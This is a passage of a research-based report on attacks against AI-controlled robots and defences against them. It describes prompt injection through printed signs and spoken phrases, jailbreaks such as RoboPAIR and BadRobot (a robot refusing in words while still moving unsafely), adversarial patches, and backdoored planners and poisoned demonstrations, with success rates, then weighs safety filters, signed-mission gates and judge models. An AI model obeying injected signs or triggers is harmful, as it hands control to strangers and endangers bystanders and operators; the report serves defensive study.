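The baseline matters most for InternVL2.5 in the driving task, where the model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign in view. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often in every task. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better ability to read text. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to hijack.

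The tasks reveal different weaknesses. In the police search, the sign gave an ordinary car a false identity, which might also fool a human pilot. The landing pictures are more worrying. They showed people on one of the two roofs, and few human pilots would land among them because of a sign.

The researchers also ran complete landings in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone chose the clear roof every time. With a sign on a roof covered in debris, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing.

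The final experiment used a small real vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. With no sign, GPT-4o ordered it forward in 4.3% of tests. A printed sign on the blocking vehicle raised this to 87.8%, and a sign beside the path raised it to 92.5%. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with the sign beside the path. In one answer, GPT-4o mentioned that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, then ordered it forward because of the sign.

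An earlier method, SceneTAP, also placed misleading text in real scenes, so UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the team works, overstates the novelty a little in saying that people had until then understood prompt injection as a purely digital problem. In the team's own comparison using GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded in 77% of the police searches, compared with 92% for the new signs on the same pictures, but in only 6% of the landings, compared with 73%.

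### Why authentication doesn't stop a sign

Securing the robot's internal messages would not help against these signs. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) studied prompt injection through the sensors of a ROS 2 robot, using five language models and 100 runs for each version of the attack. On such a robot, SROS2 can verify that a picture came from the approved camera program, but it cannot check whether the person who put up the sign in the picture has the right to give the robot orders.

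A maker could instead program the robot to take instructions only from people it can identify. Burbano and colleagues think this works in a closed setting, such as a home where a smart speaker obeys only household members. It fails on a public street or in a disaster zone, where a robot has to respond to strangers. A delivery robot should stop for a road worker holding up a stop sign, even though it can't identify the worker.

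Removing all text from camera images would have the same drawback. Self-driving cars already have trouble with road workers' signs, and a car that couldn't read them would have more. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot must decide whether an instruction fits its situation and mission. Making that judgment is much harder than checking a signature, because the same words can be right in one place and dangerous in another.

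### Spoken instructions

In August 2026 the security team BT6 demonstrated a similar attack on a Unitree Go2 robot dog at the Black Hat conference. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the team used two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model and only the robot's own camera and microphone. An attacker had to be near the robot but did not need a stolen password or altered firmware.

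Phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's input, and the robot could then behave more aggressively. The team compared its actions before, during and after the speech. In another demonstration, a printed code contained an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after the camera read it.

The headline of Antipov's article refers to the robot attacking a person, but the article gives no success rate and describes no injury. It is good evidence that speech can redirect this combination of robot and model, though it offers little evidence of how reliably.

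In the worst failures that BT6 describes, the attacker's words replace the operator's as the robot's commands, or lead the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later orders. This could happen even if all the operator's orders carried valid signatures. A stop order that passes through the same model might fail too, which is another reason to give a stop button its own circuit.

Attackers can also use speech to stop a robot without taking it over. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested four vision-language models by feeding short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into robots' audio. The attacker did not have to defeat the models' safety training, because the robots stopped as they should for a genuine alert.

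Steinberg and Gal also tried seven defences that changed the model's written instructions, and found that such defences involve a trade-off. A robot that learns to ignore a stranger's false warning may also ignore a real one, a problem similar to that of an unsigned emergency stop.

### The jailbreaks of 2024

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built RoboPAIR, a program that searches for such inputs automatically. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that within days RoboPAIR reached a 100% success rate against a Go2, a wheeled Jackal robot that used ChatGPT, and a simulator for self-driving cars. Gong and colleagues class it as a black-box attack, meaning the attacker doesn't need to see the model's inner workings.

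However, the attacker still had to give the robot instructions. If every link were authenticated, only the operator could do that, so a jailbreak alone would let a legitimate operator misuse the robot but would not let an outsider in. The same article mentions a YouTuber who used a voice command to get a robot dog with a flamethrower to shoot flames at him, which was dangerous but did not take control of the robot away from its operator.

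If a robot obeys anyone within earshot, however, a passer-by can try a jailbreak as easily as the owner can. Part of the fault is the missing check on who may give orders, as it was with the hobby drones.

Gong and colleagues cite a jailbreak attack called BadRobot, which showed that a system may refuse a request in words while still carrying out the unsafe movement. A maker who tests only the robot's answers would miss this failure.

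Alexander Robey, who led the RoboPAIR study, argued that finding such weaknesses lets developers test for them and train models to avoid them, according to GRASP Lab's *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*. Oxford Martin School's later article, *AI robots can go rogue*, is less hopeful about relying on the model. Its author, who tested such guardrails with colleagues in the United States, argues that robots that plan in human language can be tricked through that language, and that their behaviour is too open-ended to confine.

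### Pictures that contain no words

A coloured patch in the camera image can disrupt the movements of a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, even if the patch contains no text. Researchers can compute such patches, which look meaningless or odd to a person.

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a vision-language-action model has to find its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement. The paper's adversarial patch interferes with this step, so the model plans from the wrong starting point, much as a drone does when spoofed satellite signals give it a false position.

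To prepare a patch, the attacker needs full access to one model, but not to the model they want to attack. The researchers calculated theirs on one version of OpenVLA, an openly available model, and tried it on 11 others in a simulator. The patch covered 5% of the picture. The average failure rates were:

| Model | Versions attacked | Failures without the patch | Failures with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
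| OpenVLA | 3 | 28.7% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA | 4 | 5.1% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA | 4 | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| All | 11 | 12.7% | 61.6% |

A patch of random noise raised the overall failure rate only to 15.1%, so covering part of the image explains little of the new patch's effect. The best earlier attack reached 37.5%. The new patch caused very high failure rates in close relatives of the model the researchers used to make it, but much lower rates in CronusVLA, which computes movements from several consecutive images.

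The researchers tested the patch only in simulation, inserting it digitally into the camera pictures. A second patch, made from pictures of real robots, caused failures 63.7% of the time in the simulator. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on the look of the simulator, but a printed patch would also have to work despite glare, distance and people walking in front of it.

With VLA-Hijack, an attacker can make a robot fail but can't choose what it does. Despite the name, this isn't a takeover, though a failing arm can still hurt someone.

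Visual attacks without words can sometimes steer a robot. Gong and colleagues describe FlyTrap, in which researchers used a patterned umbrella to draw a person-following drone closer than it should have flown. An attacker might use this to catch the drone, but it gives much less control than a sign naming the roof to land on.

### A backdoored planner

Signs and patches act on a robot that is already working. An attacker who reaches the model earlier can train a backdoor into it.

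At the robotics conference IROS 2026, a team from Binghamton University presented a backdoor in a robot's planner, the language model that turns a request into a list of steps. Their paper, *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), assumes that many robots share one large model on a central server, and that each robot has a small set of extra numbers that adapt the model to its job. The attacker cannot reach the central model or the robot itself, and tampers only with these numbers, by supplying their training data or running the training. To activate the backdoor, the attacker must later get a trigger word into the robot's instructions.

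The researchers tried this on seven models. When an instruction contained a trigger, the compromised planners produced the attacker's harmful steps 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, their plans were harmless at least 99.4% of the time.

In a household simulator, five of the compromised planners completed chores slightly more often on average than their clean versions did. For Llama-2-7B, one of the larger models, the completion rate was 70.7% for the compromised version and 68.8% for the clean one. Testing the robot on everyday chores would therefore not have shown its owner that anything was wrong.

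The team then connected a compromised planner to a real Universal Robots arm on a wheeled base. When someone included a trigger word in a request to serve an apple, the robot used a toy knife on a toy hand. This was a demonstration, so it has no success rate. It shows, unsurprisingly, that an ordinary arm will carry out a harmful plan. The harder part of a real attack would be getting access to the planner's training.

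DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that the team also presented a defence that uses a language model to catch such attacks before the robot moves.

Authenticated links make this backdoor harder to use but don't remove it, because it is already in the robot when the first genuine order arrives. An outsider can't speak the trigger word to the pharmacy's robot if it takes requests only from staff with a key, but if it takes spoken requests from customers, any customer who knows the word can trigger the backdoor.

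### Two bad demonstrations in two hundred

Vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. A maker may collect thousands from many people and can't easily watch them all.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that a backdoor can work when only 1% of the demonstrations are poisoned. The trigger was an object in the scene. When the object was in the camera's view, the backdoor was meant to make the robot pick it up and put it on a plate, whatever the operator had asked for.

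The tests covered four models on four sets of tasks in a simulator. With the object present, the robot completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time on average. The best earlier attack succeeded 15.5% of the time with the same share of bad data, and a clean model never completed the attacker's task. Without the object, the compromised models succeeded at their normal tasks 3.8 percentage points less often than clean ones.

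The team repeated the test on a real arm, with 200 good demonstrations and two bad ones for each of four tasks:

| | Clean model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task completed, no trigger object | 50 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Attacker's task completed, trigger object present | Not tested | 46 of 80 |
| Operator's task failed, trigger object present | Not tested | 72 of 80 |

As with satellite spoofing, disrupting the robot's task was easier than making it do something specific. But in more than half the trials, the robot completed every step of the attacker's task, from reaching for the object to setting it down on the plate. Someone could trigger this takeover by leaving an object on a table.

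The 1% figure makes the attack sound easier than it was. The attacker in this study has full access to the model and controls how it trains on the good and bad demonstrations. Someone who only slips two recordings into a shared collection would have neither. In one simulated test, Huang and colleagues replaced their special training method with an ordinary one, and the attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 68.8%, but they had still used their access to the model to design the trigger object. With the special training and an object not designed this way, the rate was 20.4%.

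In the same simulated setting, 5,000 further steps of training on good data reduced the attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and the robot also got worse at its normal tasks. Blurring or compressing the camera pictures had about the same effect.

A backdoor's trigger may not have to come from outside the robot. In *Silent Sabotage*, Yang (2026) put a backdoor into language-model robot controllers by tampering with their instructions. The trigger was a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions. In simulation, the backdoor worked almost every time and could stop the robot or make it collide with something. No message arrives at the moment of the attack, so there is nothing to authenticate. But attackers can't choose when the attack happens unless they can influence the robot's tasks, so this is closer to delayed sabotage than to steering the robot.

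### What a signature on a model file proves

A maker can sign a model file as it signs a software update. If the signature is valid, someone with the maker's private key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since.

A signature check stops an outsider from swapping the model file on a cloud server or on its way to the robot. It doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the maker signed it. A maker that unknowingly trained on two bad demonstrations would sign the resulting model, and every robot would accept it.

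A signed program can contain malicious code too, but an engineer who reads it may find the lines that don't belong. In a model such as OpenVLA, the backdoor is spread among about seven billion numbers, and the ones that produce it also help produce normal behaviour. Huang and colleagues merged their changes fully into the model, leaving no separate part for an inspector to find and remove.

Testing can miss a backdoor because the backdoor changes the model's behavior only when its trigger is present. If the trigger appears by chance in a share *q* of test inputs, the probability of meeting it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a trigger that appears in one of a million inputs, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. Tests without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor either. On the real arm, the compromised model completed two fewer normal tasks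 in 80 than the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

After something goes wrong, a signature still identifies the supplier and the exact version, so the operator knows which other robots to stop. A maker could also keep signed records of who contributed each training demonstration. These records would narrow the search for bad demonstrations and might discourage contributors from submitting them, but they would not show which demonstrations were bad.

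### Reasons for doubt

Gong and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large AI models, and their findings give sceptics considerable support. They list eight representative studies of tampering with a model, seven of which required full access to the model. They write that such attacks usually also need control over the training. Someone with that much access to a robot company could probably do damage in simpler ways.

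They also find that tests of misleading instructions are still limited to particular tasks, robots and simulated settings, and that visual attacks depend on where the attacker puts the object and the angle from which the robot sees it. The field has no shared benchmark, so if one laboratory reports a 90% success rate and another reports 60%, the difference may be due more to the tests than to the attacks.

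The choice of models also weakens the evidence. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The Binghamton team's models had at most eight billion parameters, and one was a version of GPT-2, from 2019. The same rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026. But newer models are not necessarily safer, since GPT-4o followed the signs more often than the weaker model did. The Black Hat team used more recent models, and the robot still acted on a stranger's words.

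Many robots are also still easier to hijack through ordinary security flaws. A misleading sign has to work on the particular model, stay readable and be in view at the right moment. IEEE Spectrum reported that the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots gave an attacker complete access to the platform. While preparing its spoken attack on the Go2, BT6 also found several ordinary flaws in the robot, including some that let an attacker run code over the local network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

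This last argument will weaken as makers improve their security. An authenticated Bluetooth link keeps strangers out, and a company can install the fix on all its robots. A sign, however, works even on a fully patched robot, leaves no trace in the network logs, and costs almost nothing to put up. The sceptics are probably right about which attacks matter most today, which is a reason to fix the ordinary flaws first, but the others still need attention.

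### New routes and old flaws

The clearest new route is prompt injection through signs and speech. It works even if authentication is perfect, it can direct a robot as well as stop it, and researchers have demonstrated it on real machines. Older robots were immune because they couldn't read. The nearest equivalent is satellite spoofing, but that requires an attacker to transmit a convincing signal rather than just display a legible sign.

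Wordless patches are mostly a new form of an old problem, since engineers have long known that false sensor readings can mislead a machine. So far, the patches mainly make robots fail. Learned controllers do make the problem harder to contain. ArduPilot can compare a drone's satellite position with readings from its motion sensors, but a model that turns images directly into movement may produce no separate estimate to check.

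Backdoors in learned controllers are partly new. Attackers have hidden malicious code in trusted software for decades, and they can do the same to a robot with a hostile ROS 2 package. The new parts are that the maker can't find the hidden behaviour by reading the model and that an object on a table can trigger it.

Other attacks look new only because they begin with a conversation. *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented at a conference of Germany's Chaos Computer Club, showed that a single spoken or typed sentence to the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid could lead to full control of its computer. The sentence was a jailbreak, but the serious damage came from what the agent could access. A language model that talks to strangers should not have a path to the most powerful account on the machine. Unitree's Wi-Fi setup had the same fault when it ran a stranger's text with full control. As with that fault,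 the fix is for the rest of the software to treat the model's output as untrusted input and run it with as few rights as possible.

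## Can a separate check stop a hijacked model from misusing the robot?

A misleading sign or a hidden backdoor can change the output of a robot's AI model, even when every order the model received was genuine. Robot makers can limit the damage by putting a second program, which the model can't alter, between the model and the motors. This program passes on, changes or blocks each action the model proposes.

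The second program can be far simpler than the model because it doesn't have to do the robot's job. A program that only keeps a robot from hitting people needs the robot's position and speed and the people's positions. It doesn't depend on how the model reached its decision, so it works the same way whether the model is sound, mistaken or hijacked. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that engineers don't have to re-verify the checking program each time they change the controller it supervises. That suits learned controllers, which makers may retrain often.

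### A speed limit near people

A safety filter changes or blocks movements that would break physical limits. Suppose the delivery firm also uses wheeled robots, and one is heading straight towards a person standing on the pavement. The distance between them is *d*, and the smallest distance the firm allows is *m*. The robot is within its limit as long as the margin *h* = *d* − *m* is not negative.

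A filter that waited for the margin to run out would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore has to limit how fast the margin shrinks.

The usual tool for this is a control barrier function. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it, the function is zero or more only in safe states, and the robot always has some command available that keeps it from falling too fast. The permitted rate of fall drops to zero at the edge of the safe region. In the simplest version, with a constant *a*, the condition is:

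rate of change of *h* ≥ −*a* × *h*

While the person stands still, the margin shrinks at the robot's approach speed, so the condition becomes a speed limit:

approach speed ≤ *a*(*d* − *m*)

If *a* = 1 per second, *d* = 1.5 metres and *m* = 0.5 metres, the limit is 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1 metre per second. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the model's, so it cuts a command of 2 metres per second to 1 and leaves a command of 0.8 unchanged. If the model keeps outputting 2, the limit keeps falling as the robot gets closer. After three seconds, *d* − *m* is down to 5 centimetres and the limit to 5 centimetres per second.

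Real filters need more than this rule. If the person walks towards the robot at half a metre per second, the robot's speed limit in the example also drops to half a metre per second. The rule also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. With a margin of 4 metres, it permits 4 metres per second, but a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 8 metres to stop from that speed. Engineers have to build such limits into the function, and Wang and colleagues write that there is no universal formula for finding such a function. The functions engineers find are often more cautious than necessary.

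Several teams have attached these filters to vision-language-action models, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026). The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses the distance to the nearest obstacle, much like the rule above, but corrects a batch of the model's planned movements at once. In a test on a real robot, the unfiltered model knocked over a bottle, while the filtered one went around it and finished its task.

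A filter can also keep a robot from reaching its goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that this may happen even if the controller reliably reached the goal before the filter began correcting its commands. For example, a robot may halt in front of an obstacle because standing still is the permitted command closest to "straight ahead".

### Safe but not authorised

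Suppose a sign has misled the model into taking the parcel to 41 Mill Lane, although the operator ordered it to number 14. The robot passes the same person at the same distance, at 0.8 metres per second. This is below its limit of 1 metre per second, so the filter allows the command unchanged. The filter has no information about addresses, so it can't detect the error, and the robot delivers the medicine to a stranger without hurting anyone.

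An action is safe if it stays within physical limits, and authorised if it fits what the legitimate operator has approved. It can be one without the other; for example, an operator can approve a dangerous speed.

Safety sometimes depends on more than distance and speed. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas, one of the researchers behind the RoboPAIR jailbreaks, points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm may make almost the same movement in both cases, so a filter can only tell them apart if something else has correctly identified the hand.

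### Switching to a backup controller

In its simplest form, runtime assurance leaves the main controller's commands alone until the robot gets close to a limit, then switches to a backup controller that engineers have verified. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

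The main controller in that case was a human pilot. The backup could act without a diagnosis of why the pilot had stopped flying properly, and the same would be true if a model started to fly badly.

A delivery robot's backup controller might only brake. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. Runtime assurance can therefore let it drive at full speed until slightly more than half a metre of margin is left, whereas the barrier function in the example would already have slowed it down. The drawback, according to Wang and colleagues, is that control can switch back and forth between the main controller and the backup if the main controller keeps driving the robot towards its limit.

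Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control to the main controller as soon as the robot is safe from those that keep a backup controller in charge until a set condition is met. For a robot that may have been hijacked, the second arrangement seems better, with the operator's approval as the condition, because a hijacked model might misuse the robot again once it regained control.

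Both filters and backups rely on measurements. If a sensor reports that the person is half a metre further away than they are, the speed limit in the example rises from 1 to 1.5 metres per second, and the robot's half-metre safety distance disappears. Feng and colleagues list false laser-ranging signals among the attacks that can keep a robot from detecting obstacles. A designer can add a margin for sensor errors up to a certain size, but an attacker may be able to cause a larger error. The guarantees also depend on a model of how the robot moves, so worn brakes or a wet floor can invalidate them even without an attack.

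### Binding the robot to a signed mission

An authorisation gate checks whether an action fits the operator's mission. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) presents one designed for robots whose planner is a language model. The gate is meant to stop "safety-compliant mission hijacking", the paper's term for an attack in which the robot can carry out the plan and every step passes a safety check, but at least one step falls outside the mission.

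The main example is a hospital robot that has to take a medicine package to Nurse Station 101. A printed notice claims that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The planner accepts this and produces a route to Station 103 without collisions or excessive speed. Other attacks of this kind make a robot pick up the wrong container, cross an area it has no reason to enter, or film a room "for verification".

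AuthGuard-R starts with the operator's request. A program turns it into a structured mission, which lists:

- the robot that may carry it out
- the permitted actions, objects and places
- limits on speed, force and similar quantities
- conditions that must hold, such as a low battery before the robot returns to base
- an expiry time and a number that prevents replay

A language model may help draft this list, but the operator has to confirm and sign it with a private key. The planner can then propose any action. The gate translates each proposal into a standard form and compares it with the signed list. A separate safety gate checks the proposal against physical limits. The robot acts only if both gates accept the proposal.

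The gate also tracks the source of each piece of information. The planner can use text that the camera reads to judge that a corridor looks blocked, but not to change the destination, which only the operator or an authorised supervisor may do. This protects against the neighbour's misleading sign more directly than teaching the model which signs to believe.

The gate rejects any action with a missing or ambiguous field, and any mission that has expired, been completed or been issued to another robot. Riskier actions need more than one signature. For instance, entering a restricted area might require both an operator and a supervisor to sign.

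Chepuri and Srivastava suggest letting the robot take a few emergency actions without a new signature, each under narrow conditions: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe place and asking a person for help. An attacker who fakes those conditions can still interrupt the robot's work, but can't send it to an address of their choice.

### What the AuthGuard-R tests found

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions that they had written by hand. All 11 went through both with no defence and with only the safety gate. The second result was certain in advance, because the researchers had chosen actions that the safety gate would accept. With both gates in place, none of the actions went through.

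Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller, openly available Qwen2.5 7B, then did the planning. In half the trials, the misleading text came from fixed templates. In the other half, another model rewrote it after seeing how the planner had responded.

| Planner | Misleading text | Planner proposed an unauthorised action | Action passed the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 0 |
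| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 0 |
| Both | All | 109 of 240 | 0 |

The gate therefore cut the attacks' success rate from 45% to zero. The difference between the planners is a good reason to have a gate, since without one, a firm that changes its model might go from a robot that usually resists such text to one that usually obeys it. Claude's resistance was also uneven. It swapped one object for another in all ten fixed-text trials of that attack, but resisted nearly everything else.

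The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because once the gate has the signed destination and the proposed one in the same form, it can refuse a mismatch with a simple comparison. The 109 trials mostly repeat a handful of these comparisons. It is harder to translate the model's output correctly and to label where each piece of information came from. In these trials the researchers' test software attached the labels, but a real robot would have to do so while dealing with noisy speech and signs it can only partly read.

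The risk is that a mission may omit a condition the gate needs to check. In one early failure, the gate let a robot return to base when its battery wasn't low, because whoever wrote the mission had left out the low-battery condition. After the researchers added it, the gate refused the same action.

The gate refused none of seven legitimate actions. With so few trials, even a gate that wrongly refused 35% of legitimate actions would allow all seven about one time in 20.

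Chepuri and Srivastava analyse the delay the gate adds but do not measure it. The gate can verify the signature once per mission, and most of its other checks only look up an entry in a list or compare two numbers, so they should take little time compared with the planner's work. Waiting for a supervisor to approve a risky action could take much longer. The prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python and has not yet controlled a robot, either in a simulator or through ROS 2.

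The gate also suits some learned controllers better than others. It can check the object and place in a planner's proposal to "deliver package 1 to Station 101". But a vision-language-action model may produce only joint movements, so the gate would need its own vision system to identify the object the arm is reaching for, and an attacker might fool that system too.

### A second model as judge

The Binghamton team that put a backdoor in a robot's planner also built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). PROTEA uses another language model to check whether the plan is malicious. The operator has to trust that model, and PROTEA has no signed mission.

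Harmful plans can be hard to recognise because each step may look innocent on its own. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, tidy up, and later serve coffee in that cup. PROTEA first filters out objects irrelevant to the plan, then has a judge check the plan one action at a time. After each action the judge accepts, a language model updates a description of the surroundings, so the description still includes the bleach when the robot serves the coffee. If the judge calls an action malicious, the robot stops.

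To test it, the team took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into some of them, drawing on 91 examples written by hand. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The team compared PROTEA with simply showing the judge the whole plan at once. For three of the six judges, the results were:

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
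|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these judges, checking plans step by step caught no more attacks and raised many more false alarms, such as flagging a robot for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. The other three judges, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful plans when they saw the whole plan at once, and PROTEA helped them considerably. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to fit the judge.

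False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is malicious, and a checker catches 95% of malicious plans but also flags 5% of harmless ones. It would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 plans, and 50 of them would be false. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to approve everything.

Altaweel and colleagues do not report how much delay PROTEA adds. It needs two calls to a language model for each accepted step, one to judge the step and one to update its record of the surroundings, so a 20-step plan takes 40 calls. The firm could run them before the robot starts, but would have to repeat some of them whenever the plan changed. The team also ran one of the harmful plans on a real robot arm, which threw away a container of medicine. This test shows that the plan is dangerous but provides little evidence of how well PROTEA would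 stop it.

PROTEA checks for harm, so it would probably miss a parcel going to the wrong address. In the tests, all six judges had the most trouble with plans to throw away keys, wallets or phones. Whether that is harmful depends largely on what the owner wants, which a signed mission records better than a judge can guess. But PROTEA can catch a poisonous combination of steps that a carelessly written mission would have permitted. A judge that is a language model may also be misled if the description of the surroundings includes text written by an attacker.

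### Vague orders and changes of plan

When an order is vague, AuthGuard-R asks for a clearer one. If an operator requests delivery "to the office" and there are several offices, nobody can sign the mission until the operator has picked one. These questions work for parcel delivery, but they would be tiresome in a home, where people give orders such as "tidy up the kitchen". The owner could sign a broader mission instead, but that would let an attacker do more. If the mission lets the robot move anything in the kitchen, a hijacked model could put the phone in the bin without violating it.

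Sometimes a mission needs to change for a legitimate reason, for example if Station 101 really is closed. The operator can then sign a new version of the mission to replace the old one, and the gate will accept the change of destination it rejected when the instruction came from a notice on the wall. The operator can also sign alternatives in advance, such as a choice of two corridors.

A robot that has lost contact can't receive a new version, so alternatives set in advance matter most for drones. The fallback behaviour also has to be on the list, or the gate might block a drone from flying home.

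An operator who is asked to approve a change can also be fooled. If the planner believes a false notice, it may ask the operator to approve Station 103, and a busy operator who trusts the robot may sign. The mission would then go where the attacker wanted, even though the signature was genuine. A request for a change should therefore show the operator where the information came from, ideally with the picture of the notice.

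### When the gate can't trust its own computer

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that, under their assumptions, even an attacker who completely controls the planner can get an unauthorised action past the gate only by breaking the cryptography. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the gate, its clock or its record of finished missions, and cannot bypass the gate to send commands directly to the motors.

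The Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots gave outsiders full control of the robots' computers, so an intruder could have switched off any gate running on them. The intruder couldn't have forged a mission, because the robot would hold only the operator's public key, but wouldn't have needed one with the gate off.

A gate would survive such a break-in if it ran on its own small processor and was wired so that every motor command had to pass through it. Chepuri and Srivastava mention hardware isolation as a possibility and keep the gate small partly for this reason. The wiring matters as much as the processor, because if the main computer can bypass the gate, the gate protects only against a misled model.

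The gate fails if it receives a false position, no matter where it runs. If the robot's location system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate will apply its rules correctly and still approve a delivery in the wrong room. Spoofed satellite signals would cause the same failure in a drone's gate.

### The cost of refusing

AuthGuard-R fails closed, so it refuses ordinary actions when something goes wrong with its records, its clock or its own software. If the gate let the planner's commands through whenever it crashed, an attacker would have a reason to crash it. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a careless set-up could make the gate behave this way by accident.

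If the gate fails closed, some attacks that would have taken over a robot will only stop it. That is worthwhile for a hospital robot but riskier for a drone in flight, so the pre-approved emergency actions have to work even when the rest of the gate doesn't. A fault shared by every robot could also stop the firm's whole fleet at once.

### Replication

The evidence is strongest for the physical limits. Hobbs and colleagues list uses of runtime assurance in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft, and several teams have separately applied barrier functions to learned controllers. But most of this work deals with accidents and ordinary errors, and an attacker who knows the limits can look for harmful actions within them.

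Nobody outside the original team appears to have replicated the AuthGuard-R results yet. PROTEA's figures come from its own developers, who tested it on plans they built. Neither planner in the AuthGuard-R trials is among the strongest models of late 2026, although that matters less because the gate doesn't depend on the planner behaving well.

A convincing replication would have other researchers write the missions and attacks, and would run the gate on a moving robot that has to read real signs. It would also include several hundred ordinary jobs, some with legitimate changes halfway through, to measure how often the gate wrongly refuses work and how long it keeps people waiting. Chepuri and Srivastava plan their own tests in a simulator and with ROS 2.

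## Does more onboard autonomy protect the operator's authority or weaken it?

A robot with a signed mission and a good enough controller can do its whole job with its radio switched off. This prevents attackers from hijacking it by radio, but also prevents its operator from recalling it. Suppose the medicine drone leaves for Mill Lane without a link, and two minutes later the pharmacist notices that the parcel contains the wrong bottle. The firm can't stop the drone from delivering the parcel, even though the order was genuine and no stranger interfered.

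Switching off the link also closes only one command channel. If someone changed the destination through the setup interface before take-off, the employee can't correct it in flight. Attacks that use false satellite signals or misleading signs also still work.

Much of the public evidence on this trade-off comes from the war in Ukraine, where jamming has pushed both armies to look for alternatives to radio.

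### Control by cable

One alternative is to keep the link but run it through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. In *20% to 70%*, Vivdych (2026) reports that such drones make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. The figure probably comes from the Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, because the article includes the same video interview as LB.ua's *Олександр Півненко* (2026).

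The fiber-optic cable carries the pilot's orders out and the drone's video back, so an outsider has no radio signal to jam, record or imitate. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* calls the risk of disrupted control negligible and the risk of interception "virtually nonexistent". The cable protects against hijacking and still lets the pilot recall the drone.

A fibre-optic link limits a drone's range and freedom of movement. In January 2026 most Ukrainian units flew these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). The spool weighs more than a kilogram and changes the drone's balance. The fibre has no protective sheath, so a kink or uneven winding can ruin it, and one crew made several trips under fire to collect drones that turned out to be defective. A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press (2025) that long flights have to be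 low and straight to keep the cable from sagging or snagging, and that frost can make it glint.

Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found 100-kilometre reels on sale in Russia. But longer cables need heavier spools and have become expensive. A Ukrainian buyer, Dimko Zhluktenko, told 404 Media (2026) that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to about $2,500. Cables can also be attacked. Chapple, in *'Smart Barbed Wire'*, describes a Ukrainian fence that snags and cuts them, which breaks the operator's link to the drone just as jamming breaks a radio link.

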